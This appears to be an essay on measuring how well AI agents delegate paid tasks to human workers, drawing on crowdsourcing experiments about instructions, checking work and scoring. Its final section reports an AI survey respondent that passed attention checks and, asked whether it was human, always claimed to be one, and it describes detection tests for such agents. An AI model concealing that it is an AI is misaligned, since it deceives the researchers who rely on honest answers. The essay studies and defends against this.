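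If 17 of 20 such workers succeed at the first attempt, the score is 85%. With so few workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the test could not distinguish this delegator from one that scored 75%. Evaluators should also write their own instruction and have similar workers try it at the same shops. If 90% of those workers succeed, the delegator's 85% is close to the best anyone could expect.

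The choice of shops matters as much as the number of workers. An instruction that never defines "step" may fail at every doorway with a sill, yet it would score 100% if twenty workers all used it at one level doorway. The test should use many shops, including some with awkward doorways, and report the results for those separately.

Workers may ask few clarifying questions because the text is clear or because they are guessing. Suppose workers given one text ask an average of 0.1 questions each and 60% succeed, while workers given another ask 0.5 and 95% succeed. The second text is better, even though it takes more of the delegator's time. Evaluators should also record the share of workers who fail without asking anything, because the delegator gets no warning of those failures.

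### Checking

Suppose the evaluators hand a delegator 300 reports from the shop survey, of which they know that 60 are invented. The delegator makes these decisions:

| | Accepts | Refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| Invented reports | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

It rejects 48 of the 60 invented reports, a detection rate of 80%. It also rejects 12 of the 240 honest reports, a false-rejection rate of 5%, so 12 honest workers go unpaid. Of the 240 reports it accepts, 12 (5%) are invented. The detection rate exceeds the false-rejection rate by 75 percentage points, which only just meets the honesty threshold for workers with no future earnings to lose.

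The delegator's total spending would not show any of these mistakes. The delegator pays $8 for each of 240 reports, or $1,920, and a perfect checker would have paid the same. But $96 of that goes to 12 people who stayed at home instead of the 12 honest workers who should have received it.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. This delegator makes the right decision on 276 of the 300 reports, or 92%, but one that accepted everything would score 80% without catching any invented reports. The share of accepted work that is false is also misleading, because it depends on how many reports the workers invent. If only six of the 300 reports were invented, a checker with the same two rates would accept about one of them, and less than 0.5% of the accepted work would be false. About three-quarters of the reports it refused would be from honest workers.

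A delegator can usually raise its detection rate by being more suspicious, so neither that rate nor its rate of wrongful refusals means much without the other. Suppose a stricter checker catches 90% of inventions and refuses 15% of good reports. On the same batch, it lets through six fewer inventions and refuses 24 more honest workers. It is better only if accepting one invention does more harm than four wrongful refusals.

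Honest mistakes need a separate test. Suppose the evaluators add 50 reports containing honest mistakes, such as a photograph of the shop next door, and the delegator catches 20 of them, or 40%. Pooling these with the invented reports would give a detection rate of 62%, which is inaccurate for both kinds. The delegator can catch an invented report by finding that its photograph was copied from the web, but a worker who misjudges a sill sends a genuine photograph. Honest mistakes and inventions also call for different responses, so evaluators should record what the delegator does about each bad report as well as whether it notices the problem.

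Evaluators can get realistic fabricated reports by paying people to write them without leaving home. For honest mistakes, they can use errors that a second visitor corrected after pilot visits. Errors that evaluators make up themselves may be easier to spot than real ones.

Xu, Du and colleagues also argue for separately scoring verification, which they treat as a capability distinct from planning and execution. If a system marks work as complete and an independent check then fails it, they propose judging any change to the system's checker by missed defects, false rejections and assessment effort. They would measure the quality of the deliverable and the return on delegating the work separately. The survey reports no results from these proposals.

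The separation matters because honest workers can make a delegator that never checks look good. Assessment effort belongs in the score because a delegator could catch nearly all bad work by paying for a second visit to every shop. The survey mostly concerns AI systems checking their own digital work, where a false rejection wastes computing time, whereas a false rejection here costs somebody $8.

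### Integration

Evaluators test integration by giving the delegator a packet of accepted answers whose faults they already know. Suppose the packet covers 300 shops. The answers are complete and consistent for 270 shops, two visitors disagree about 15, and an answer is missing for the other 15. The delegator copies 268 of the complete entries correctly, flags 9 of the disagreements and marks 12 of the gaps as unknown. Its accuracy is 289/300, or 96%, but it caught only 60% of the disagreements and 80% of the gaps. Evaluators should also count false alarms, because a delegator that marks every entry "unconfirmed" would catch every problem but produce a useless report.

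The score should cover only problems that the delegator could have detected from the packet. On some graduate-level science questions in the experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask itself with at least 90% confidence, asked no human, and still reached a wrong final answer. The step that combined the answers had no way to catch this. Such a failure should not count against integration if the wrong answers looked consistent and well supported. But if the packet includes photographs that contradict an answer, missing the contradiction is an integration failure.

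### Cost and time for the whole job

Stage tests with fixed inputs don't measure how the stages interact or whether an agent can recover from a poor start, so evaluators also need to run the whole job from goal to finished report.

Cost per accepted result can reward poor checking. The delegator in the 300-report example pays $1,920 for 240 accepted reports, or $8 each. A delegator that accepted all 300 would pay $2,400, which is also $8 each. Per correct report, the delegator that checks pays $8.42 and the one that doesn't pays $10. These figures leave out the cost of checking. If checking cost more than $1.20 a report, accepting everything would be cheaper per correct report, but a fifth of the accepted reports would be false. The error rate therefore has to appear next to the cost.

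The total should include all the resources that the delegator uses. Zhu and Cai want evaluators to count all model and tool use, including calls to subordinate models and to models that criticise the work, because extra roles can add attempts that might otherwise go unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "delegation overhead" for the resources needed to negotiate, draw up contracts, verify results and run the delegator itself. They point out that for short, low-stakes tasks this overhead can exceed the value of the task.

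Yi and colleagues provide a formula for weighing success against cost. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c and produces something worth V when it succeeds, its expected net value is sV − c. Suppose one delegator produces a usable survey 70% of the time for $2,500 and another does so 80% of the time for $2,900. The dearer one is the better choice when

V > ($2,900 − $2,500)/(0.80 − 0.70) = $4,000.

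Evaluators need at least two figures for time, the total from goal to finished report and the time the user spends. An AI agent might write its instructions in a minute and then wait three days for workers, so a faster model would barely change the total. The user's time can matter more, since two delegators may produce equally accurate surveys while one asks its user to judge forty doubtful doorways. Xu, Du and colleagues recommend recording effort by stage, including the effort people spend specifying, supervising and correcting the work.

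### A skilled human as the baseline

Whether 243 correct entries for $2,400 is a good result for an AI agent depends on the shops and the workers. The natural comparison is with a skilled human delegator who has the same goal, budget, deadline and pool of workers. If the human gets 270 correct entries, the ratio of the AI agent's result to the human's is 243/270, or 0.9.

Evaluators should assign workers at random to the AI or human delegator, and no worker should visit the same shop for both, since the second visit would be easier. Evaluators need several human delegators because people who manage surveys differ in skill. These people should have run similar jobs before, since outperforming someone who has never written instructions for strangers would mean little.

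The evaluators also have to decide whether the budget covers the human delegator's wages. If the human works for 15 hours at $40 an hour, taking that $600 out of the $2,400 leaves a quarter less for visits and, at the same success rate, about 203 correct entries. The AI agent's ratio then rises from 0.9 to 1.2, if its computing costs are negligible. Both ratios are worth reporting, because the first compares how well the two delegate and the second compares their value for money.

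Existing benchmarks make parts of this comparison. Xu, Du and colleagues describe GDPval, in which experts compare deliverables from AI models and professionals without knowing which is which. CentaurBench ranks AI models separately on producing a deliverable and on guiding a weaker model to produce it. The guidance ranking is close to a delegation score, but its workers are AI models, so it doesn't cover problems that arise with human workers, such as misreading a notice in the rain or reporting a visit they skipped to save the bus fare.

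### One score or several?

An overall score is appealing because users mostly care about the finished survey and what it cost. It also keeps evaluators from rewarding skills that don't affect the result. For example, a user has no reason to mind a mediocre task list if the delegator makes up for it later.

An overall score holds only for the conditions of the test. For example, one agent might write instructions that succeed 95% of the time but never check the work. Another might write instructions that succeed only 70% of the time but catch 90% of failures and order one repeat visit for each failure it catches. With honest workers, the first agent's survey is 95% correct and the second's is 89%. If workers invent a fifth of the visits, the first falls to 76% and the second to 78%. Someone who chose between the agents by their overall scores with honest workers would therefore pick the worse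 one for the dishonest pool.

Some experimental evidence suggests that final quality can hide differences in delegation. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 AI models pass subtasks to one another and varied what each could learn about the others' strengths. Across 23,375 task runs, average quality barely changed between conditions, but the share of handovers that went to the most suitable model ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%.

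Delegation skill may still be worth measuring, because it probably had no effect on quality here only because the models seldom delegated. When they had no information about one another, they made 0.41 handovers per task on one set of tasks and 0.17 and 0.02 on the other two, too few to move the average much. Gao and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that perfect delegation would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points. Stage scores should be more closely linked to the result in a job such as the shop survey, which depends on delegation throughout.

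For safety, the stage scores matter more than the total. If a low total comes from one bad stage, it is weak support for an inability argument, because a user or another AI system might supply that stage. Zhu and Cai also reject a single autonomy score and recommend varying the model, interface, memory, verifier and number of retries independently. The most useful report would give all the stage scores alongside one end-to-end result, such as the cost per correct entry. The scores would still only suggest where a particular job failed, and tracing the failure to a stage would take further experiments.

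### Who should grade

The evaluators can't use the delegator's acceptance decisions as the grade, because those decisions are part of what the test measures. For the shop survey, they must send people they trust to the shops to record the correct answers. A program can then compute most checking and integration scores by counting.

Scoring coverage and self-containedness requires judgment. An AI judge is inexpensive, but Xu, Du and colleagues warn that its scores depend on the criteria, the evidence and the model used. They cite StartupBench, where judging each criterion in a separate session agreed with experts more often than making one overall judgment. A model that both delegates and grades may also overlook the same omissions twice. It is safer to use a different model for grading and have human experts grade a sample without knowing whether a human or an AI agent produced the work.

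Detailed criteria make graders more consistent when they score the finished product. Expert freelancers on UpBench wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and a job counts as complete only if it meets every one they labelled critical or important. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a client might still not accept work that passes, because quick checks don't fully capture taste, polish or communication. This hardly matters if the product is a list of opening hours, but if it is a logo, the client should probably be one of the graders.

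## Experiments with human requesters on splitting work and writing instructions

Much of what researchers know about how well people delegate to strangers comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where *requesters* (as it calls human delegators) post small tasks for workers. In early 2010, the most common fee for a task was three cents. Experiments on the site cover both splitting work and writing instructions. They give evaluators tested methods and a rough idea of how well human delegators do.

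### Splitting a job whose parts depend on each other

Kittur (2015) illustrates the difficulty by imagining a hundred workers who can each change whatever they like in an academic paper. They would repeat each other's edits and make conflicting changes, and none would know the whole paper. His commentary introduces a reprint of *Soylent* (2010), in which Bernstein, Little and colleagues offered a solution.

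Soylent connected Microsoft Word to Mechanical Turk so that a writer could select a paragraph and have workers shorten or proofread it. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of the work returned on such open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did too little. One, given a paragraph full of errors, corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", the one word a browser would have underlined. Others did too much, like the worker who reworded a phrase by inserting ten synonyms in a row.

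The remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, gives different parts of the edit to different people:

1. *Find.* Ten workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. *Fix.* Three to five other workers rewrite each of those passages. They see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
3. *Verify.* Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, which appear in random order. Nobody who wrote a rewrite for that paragraph can vote on it.

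A worker who both finds and fixes errors can choose the easiest one and stop, so under Find-Fix-Verify, the worker who fixes a passage doesn't choose it. Collecting several rewrites of each passage also protects against bad ones. If 30% of rewrites are bad and workers err independently, three rewrites of the same passage will all be bad only 2.7% of the time.

Soylent cut five test texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average of $1.41 a paragraph. The work took about two minutes, but waiting for workers to accept the tasks took another 18. In a proofreading test on texts with 49 errors, Soylent caught 33, compared with 15 for Word's checker, and corrected 29 of the 33.

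Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at judging edits than at writing them, but their proofreading test supports this better than their shortening test. In proofreading, 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, and the voters still chose good ones for most errors. In shortening, 37 of 126 suggestions were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these along with 15 good ones, so the share of ungrammatical suggestions fell only from 29% to 20%. The results probably differ because proofreading voters picked the best of several corrections and needed only one good candidate, while shortening voters had to flag every bad suggestion.

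Splitting the work also created errors. In one technical text, two workers made cuts that were each reasonable but didn't fit together, because neither could see what the other was doing. Evaluators should attribute such an error to how the work was split, since better workers would not have prevented it.

### Letting workers make the plan

Soylent's designers had to decide in advance how to divide an edit. CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, left part of that decision to the workers. Its design follows MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines, and it has three kinds of task. In a *partition* task, a worker divides the job, for example by outlining an article. In *map* tasks, other workers each do a small piece, such as finding one fact for a heading and giving its source. In a *reduce* task, someone merges the pieces, for example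 by turning the facts under a heading into a paragraph.

The researchers used CrowdForge to produce five articles about New York City, which took an average of 36 tasks and cost an average of $3.26 each. For comparison, they paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers rated each article. The CrowdForge articles averaged 4.01 out of 5 and the solo articles 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city scored 3.95. The 0.26-point gap between the CrowdForge and solo articles is about 1.2 standard deviations of the article scores, but with only 13 articles it barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05).

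Splitting made a bigger difference for a table comparing family cars. CrowdForge produced one through 54 tasks for $3.70, while the researchers could not get any worker to make a similar table alone, even for more money.

One of the New York articles suffered badly from a poor outline, because every later task depended on it. To test a safeguard, the researchers had twenty workers outline an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then had twenty more each combine the best parts of three of those outlines. When other workers compared an original with a merged outline, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that merging can work better than voting for the best original, but they didn't run such a vote. The best evidence for their view is that three merged outlines were more popular than the top original, the best result a vote could have produced.

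Their hardest job was to turn a paper from *Science* into a news story, which cost about $100. Workers given the paper and asked for its most important point found the task too large. It became manageable when they saw only the abstract, along with another paper's abstract and the opening of a news story about that other paper. Experts rated the resulting openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. All of the openings left out an important finding, that nobody could predict which songs would become popular. The *Science* paper's author remarked that many professional reporters had missed this too, so splitting the work may not have caused the omission.

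Turkomatic (2012) handed more of the planning to workers. A worker decided whether a task was simple enough to do straight away and, if it wasn't, split it into parts. Other workers then did the same for each part until only simple tasks remained, and workers combined the answers. Requesters could watch and edit the plan as it developed. Planning by workers alone was only partly successful, and quality improved substantially when requesters intervened.

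In both systems, some of the skill in splitting up the work comes from the workers. An AI agent could pay someone $20 to plan the shop survey, then earn a high coverage score by following the plan. This may be a sensible way to do the survey, but evaluators should record who wrote the plan, because the score would depend on whom the agent happened to hire.

### When the plan has to change

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into fixed sequences of linked tasks with structured handovers. These teams needed about half the working time of teams that managed themselves.

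In 2017 Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine published a less favourable account of workflows, based on case studies of 22 workers in six web-development teams. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped workers from adapting the plan when the job required it. They argued that all sufficiently complex work requires such adaptation, so fixed workflows may never be enough for it. The study describes how the problem arises but does not measure how large its effects are. Its findings are compatible with the time savings in the earlier experiment, because a fixed sequence can be fast when the plan is right and still work poorly when the plan turns out to be wrong.

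When people work in sequence and one drops out, everyone later in the sequence has to wait for a replacement, according to 1Cademy, a site of collaborative research notes. People who rarely talk to those further along may also make design decisions that the later workers can't use.

This problem affects little of the shop survey, because one visit rarely depends on another, so an AI agent that did well on the survey might still manage a website project badly. Evaluators could make the survey more demanding by changing the goal partway through. For example, after 150 visits the user might also want to know which shops have an accessible toilet. The delegator would have to rewrite the remaining tasks, tell workers who had already accepted the old version, and decide whether to pay for return visits. Evaluators could measure how long the change takes to reach the workers and how many visits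 still follow the old instructions.

### How well people write instructions

Another Soylent feature let users ask for any change to a document in their own words. To test it, Bernstein and colleagues recruited five students and five administrative staff and showed each of them a text before and after a change, such as a story moved from past to present tense. They didn't describe the change, so that participants had to find their own words for it. One of the researchers, who knew Mechanical Turk well, wrote five more requests.

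Five workers attempted each request. On average, 88% understood the request and made an honest effort, and 70.8% produced a flawless result. Misunderstandings typically arose when a request had two requirements. For example, workers asked to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse often read only the first requirement and just found a picture.

These figures are a useful starting point for a human baseline, but they don't depend only on how well people wrote the instructions. The request form included a suggestion to add an example and a preview of what workers would see, which probably helped the writers. The researchers also didn't first screen workers for their ability to do the job well, so some of the failures may have been caused by the workers rather than the instructions.

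Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, found fewer problems with requesters' tasks than they expected, although requesters have a reputation for writing confusing ones. They collected one task from each of 135 requesters on Mechanical Turk and asked workers to rate its vocabulary, its order and how clearly it specified the data to supply. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5. The most common omission was an explanation of when the requester would refuse the work, which 77% of the tasks lacked.

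These ratings may overstate how well human requesters in general write instructions. Wu and Quinn suspect that people who write bad instructions get bad results and leave the site, and 128 of the 135 requesters had posted tasks before. Their raters also judged screenshots without doing the tasks. Someone reading the shop-survey instructions at home might find them clear and notice the missing rule about sills only at a shop door.

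A second experiment compared eight versions of one task, which asked workers to extract information from a picture and supply shortened web links. One version broke all seven of the usual guidelines for instructions, and each of the others followed a single guideline. Accuracy was 30 percentage points higher when the instructions named the tools to use than when they followed no guideline. With only 15 workers per version, even this difference fell just short of the 32 points needed for statistical significance. The clearest difference, 50 points, was between the version that named the tools and the one that only made each question answerable on its own. Many workers had failed to shorten the links, and naming the tools addressed that mistake.

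When the instructions explained the grounds for refusal, the share of workers who accepted the task after seeing it was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that followed no guideline. That text was 199 words long, while the others averaged about 91, so the length may have put people off more than the rules did. An evaluator who studies only workers who accepted the task would miss this effect. A delegator that states its criteria clearly could get good results from those workers and still wait days to fill all 300 visits.

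### Trying a task on a few workers first

Requesters can find some of these problems cheaply by testing their instructions. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues proposed in 2017 that requesters give every new task to three to seven paid workers, who try it on a few examples and comment on the design, and then revise it before publishing.

In one experiment, seven experienced requesters each designed three tasks: classifying websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, copying the answer to a search query from a web page, and summarising a video. The tasks had known difficulties. For example, workers could reasonably disagree about how to classify a neutral newspaper report on a court decision in favour of legalisation. After a small trial, the requesters revised their designs. The researchers then ran the original and revised versions with randomly assigned workers,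 and the requesters compared the results without knowing which version had produced them.

The requesters preferred the results of the revised tasks to those of the originals in 51 of 82 comparisons (62%). Because the workers were similar in both groups, the improvement must come from the task design. This is good evidence that requesters cause some of the bad work they receive. Gaikwad and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that a significant result with only seven participants implies a large effect. The statistical test used all 82 comparisons and treated them as independent, even though the same few people made them. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the revised results were.

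Almost half of the workers' comments (49%) were about the task's interface and accessibility. Others pointed out vague instructions, missing examples and bad grammar. An AI delegator that only rewrites its text after a trial would therefore fail to fix many of the problems workers report.

For the shop survey, five trial visits would cost $40, less than 2% of the budget. But if 10% of doorways have an awkward sill, five randomly chosen shops have only a 41% chance of including one. Choosing shops that look difficult in online photographs would be more useful. An evaluator can record whether a delegator runs a trial, which cases it chooses, and whether it changes the instructions in response to the results.

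### What workers know about the purpose

Chandler and Kapelner (2013) measured how much knowing the purpose of a task affects workers. They hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to mark objects in medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They told a second group nothing about the purpose, and a third only that their work would be thrown away.

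Workers who knew the purpose of the work were more likely to take part and marked more images than those who didn't, with no significant difference in quality. Workers who expected their work to be thrown away marked about as many images as the uninformed group, but less accurately.

The comparison between the informed and uninformed groups suggests that when work is unwitting, concealing its purpose reduces recruitment and output more than accuracy. A delegator can make up for fewer willing workers by advertising for longer or to more people, so workers' lower motivation alone is unlikely to prevent much harmful delegation.

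The experiment probably understates how much withholding the purpose harms the work in jobs like the shop survey. Every group had the same adequate instructions for marking cells, so knowing the purpose could affect how hard people worked but could teach them little about what to do. In the survey, knowing the purpose also helps workers decide what to do, as with the ramp at the side door. Chandler and Kapelner counted and graded the images but did not measure useful things that workers did without being asked. Their uninformed workers also had no explanation, so the result may not apply to workers who believe a false one.

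### Briefs for colleagues and for AI systems

*Compass vs Railway Tracks*, a January 2026 study, compared the instructions people write for humans and for AI. Sixteen Google employees each chose a project that would take months, then spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a new human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system. The briefs for AI averaged 346 words and those for colleagues 175, though lengths varied widely.

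All 16 participants told the AI system exactly what to produce. About half told it which sources to use, and a similar number specified when it had to stop and report back. When briefing colleagues, they put more emphasis on why the project mattered and left more decisions open. One software engineer expected that an AI system told to use a database would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. He thought a colleague would understand the unstated need for something simple.

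The participants never gave the briefs to anyone, so the study records what they believe about the two recipients, not which brief works better. All the participants worked for one large technology company and had extensive experience with AI tools.

A stranger from a marketplace shares little background with the delegator, as the AI system in the study did, and can't be expected to guess that sills matter. The stranger also has limited time, like the colleague, and may not read a long text. The brief for a stranger therefore has to define more than the colleague's brief does, in fewer words than the AI system's. CrowdForge's use of worked examples suggests one way to do this. A photograph of a sill with the label "counts as a step" could replace a paragraph of definitions.

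### What carries over to AI delegators

Evaluators can reuse these experimental designs almost unchanged. They can show an AI delegator the desired result without describing the task, then compare its instructions with a human's the way Gaikwad and colleagues compared original and revised task designs. They can also compare a job the delegator has split up with the same job done by one worker for the same total pay, as the CrowdForge researchers did.

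The numbers are less reusable. Soylent's 70.8% comes from 15 requests for small changes to documents, and from the workers who happened to be on the site around 2010. An AI agent today could make most of those changes itself, and would be more likely to pay people for work such as visiting shops.

Prices also affect which methods make sense. Soylent could have ten people search each paragraph for problems because it paid each of them eight cents. At $8 a visit, sending ten people to every shop would cost $24,000. Voting on photographs costs less because nobody has to travel. At Soylent's four cents a vote, three votes on each of 300 doorways would cost $36, and even at ten times that price, the votes would cost less than checking a fifth of the shops in person. A delegator that understands the reason for Find-Fix-Verify would use several people where they are cheap, as in voting on photographs.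 Using the same pattern for shop visits would waste most of its budget.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) uses the same methods to organise sequences of calls to language models, which take the place of human workers. Success there wouldn't show that a model can plan work for people, who may have to pay for travel and who decide whether a task is worth accepting.

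An AI delegator may find it easier than a person to run trials and change plans. It can rewrite 300 tasks as easily as one, so it need not keep to the fixed workflows that Retelny and her colleagues criticised. But workers still need time to read a new instruction, and may already have done the work under the old one. An AI delegator that revises often could therefore be harder to work for than a human who revises once, and evaluators should count the visits wasted by each revision.

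## Experiments on catching careless, false and mistaken work

A worker can skip the task even when the instruction is clear, so the delegator also has to check what comes back. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers five cents to rate a Wikipedia article and suggest improvements. Of the 210 suggestions, 102 (48.6%) were useless. Some consisted of the word "None", and some workers pasted the same sentence under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, probably too little time to read the article.

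In a second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before they rated it. Only 7 of 277 responses (2.5%) now contained useless text, and the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between the workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

Kittur and colleagues suggest that the new questions helped because they signalled that somebody would check the answers, and because they made faking a believable response about as much work as answering honestly. A worker who has counted the references and chosen keywords has already looked through the article, so making up the rating saves almost no effort.

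The fall from 48.6% to 2.5% probably overstates the change in behaviour, because workers in the two experiments wrote different kinds of text and keywords are easier to supply than criticism. The extra time workers spent could also be due to the longer task rather than greater care. With only 14 articles, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. Still, a drop this large probably reflects at least some real reduction in cheating.

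The method is harder to use in the shop survey. Kittur and colleagues could count the references themselves, but an AI agent cannot see the shop, and if it can look up a fact online, the worker can usually look it up from home. The agent therefore needs answers from somebody who has been to the shop.

### Questions with known answers

A *gold question* is a task with a known answer, mixed in unmarked with the other tasks to test the worker. The delegator first gets the answer from someone it trusts, then compares each worker's answer with it.

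Suppose the delegator pays people to look at doorway photographs and say whether each one shows a step. A worker who guesses is right half the time, and a careful worker 90% of the time. How well gold questions separate the two depends on how many the delegator asks and how many mistakes it allows.

| Gold questions per worker | Mistakes allowed | Guessers who pass | Careful workers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
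| 5 | 0 | 3% | 41% |
| 5 | 1 | 19% | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 7% |
| 20 | 5 | 2% | 1% |

At four cents a photograph, twenty gold questions, whose answers are already known, cost 80 cents per worker. Twenty gold shop visits would cost $160 per worker, and most workers will not make that many visits. The delegator can afford only one or two gold shops per worker, so it should ask something about them that is hard to guess. A worker who makes up answers has an even chance of guessing whether a shop has a step, but almost no chance of guessing the wording of a handwritten notice on the door.

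Gold questions also wear out, since workers who talk to each other can pass on the answers.

### Several workers on the same question

A delegator with no known answers can give the same task to several people and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five workers, it is right 94% of the time. However, sending three people to every shop would cost $7,200, and a majority vote gives a careless worker as much weight as a careful one.

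Suppose three workers disagree about one shop. Ana reports a step, and Ben and Carla report none. From their other work, the delegator knows how often each of them answers "step":

| Worker | Answers "step" when there is one | Answers "step" when there is none | Answer for this shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 5% | Step |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | No step |
| Carla | 60% | 30% | No step |

If 40% of all the shops have a step, the delegator can multiply that share by the probability of each answer, and do the same for shops without one:

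- Step: 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0608
- No step: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0147

The probability of a step is 0.0608/(0.0608 + 0.0147), or about 81%. The majority is probably wrong.

This calculation needs the workers' error rates, which seem to require known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without any. Their application was patient records, where the true answer may not be available. The method alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a piece of crowdsourcing software, sets out. For the survey, the procedure would be:

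1. Start with a rough probability for each shop, such as the share of workers who reported a step. For the shop above, this is one third.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each worker's error rates. If the probabilities for all of Ben's shops add up to 40 steps, and the shops where he answered "no step" contribute 16 of them, he misses 16/40, or 40%.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for every shop, as in the example.
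4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates a low error rate for Ana because she usually agrees with the other workers at shops where most of them agree. It therefore needs more than one worker at some shops, but not at all of them. Sending three people instead of one to 60 of the 300 shops would add 120 visits, or $960, and the delegator could then use the estimated error rates at the remaining shops too.

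Dawid and Skene's model has a serious weakness when workers copy. It assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If most of the workers copy answers from the same old web page, the model will rate the copiers as reliable and Ana, who actually went, as the bad worker.

*Peer prediction* pays workers according to how well their answers predict other workers' answers. It is related to the agreement game that Tomašev and colleagues list among their ways to verify work. Paying only for agreement would fail, because everyone could agree by always answering "no step". One solution is to give a worker a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same shop and take away a point if the worker's answer about one shop matches the colleague's answer about a different shop, so that workers who always say "no step" score zero.

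If visitors are 90% accurate and 40% of shops have steps, two honest workers give the same answer 82% of the time for the same shop and 51% of the time for different shops, so they average 0.31 points. At $20 a point, an honest visit earns about $6, enough to cover the effort of going, and an invented answer earns nothing on average. The delegator could add a flat $2 and spend about the usual $8 a visit, but it would need two visits to each shop. Peer prediction also has the same weakness as the Dawid-Skene method, because two workers who ask the same language model about the same shop will agree more often than chance and collect the bonus without visiting.

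### Photographs as evidence

Physical evidence is attractive because it doesn't depend on other workers. Photographs are already common in this market. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found requests for a photograph in 37.1% of 779 task listings, nearly all of them on RentAHuman.

The photograph in the earlier example was strong evidence because 95% of workers who made the visit could send a convincing one, compared with only 20% of workers who made it up. If image generators raised the second figure to 80%, the photograph would be very weak evidence of a visit. The delegator could choose a word for the worker to write by hand and hold up at the door, but software may be able to add that too. A worker would find it harder to fake a photograph that matches something they have not seen, such as another visitor's photograph of the same doorway from last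 week.

Photographs are still good evidence of honest mistakes. If a worker went to the shop and misjudged the sill, the delegator can correct the answer from the photograph without another visit.

### Workers who use AI

Researchers first measured AI use by crowd workers soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise medical abstracts. They combined keystroke records with a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. The estimate is based on only 46 summaries, and language models can easily write summaries of this kind.

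A larger experiment followed within weeks on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about 30% of workers used a language model for the same kind of task. Directly asking workers not to use one, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

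Using AI does not always make the work worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones. Summaries by people told not to use AI kept fewer keywords than other human summaries. A delegator that only wants a good summary might therefore do better to allow AI. But an AI agent that pays a person for a summary is usually paying for human judgement, and if the worker gets the text from a chatbot, the agent has bought something it could have produced itself.

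Later evidence suggests that AI use is much rarer across ordinary online research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it on only 1% of submissions. The researchers detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The true figure may be higher because they did not see the workers' use of other AI services, though selecting people who used ChatGPT every week biases the estimate upward.

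The two results are compatible, because people are far more tempted to use AI when summarising a dense abstract than when answering most survey questions. A delegator should expect the rate to depend heavily on the task. In the shop survey, for example, a chatbot could easily write a paragraph about the visit but would have no information about the shop moving its ramp that morning.

Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for the others. They paid for all 60 submissions in which workers had used AI against instructions. With so little chance of losing their pay, workers who cared only about money and effort would have used AI whenever it helped. Most did not, so it seems that many people follow the rules without being checked, or that AI saves them little on these tasks. Because the approval rate is so high, a human delegator's acceptance of work is almost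 no evidence of how it was done.

### AI systems that pose as workers

Some submissions may involve no person. The usual defence in surveys is the *attention check*, a gold question that tests only whether the respondent is reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it 20 such checks, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). When asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17.

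The o4-mini model is now old, and attention checks don't stop current models. Westwood's experiment showed what an AI respondent could do but didn't measure how many are on the platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) investigated that question with 12 detection tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, and more than 16% of them failed some of the tests, so they kept five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. These tests looked for unnatural typing, for example, or for responses to instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

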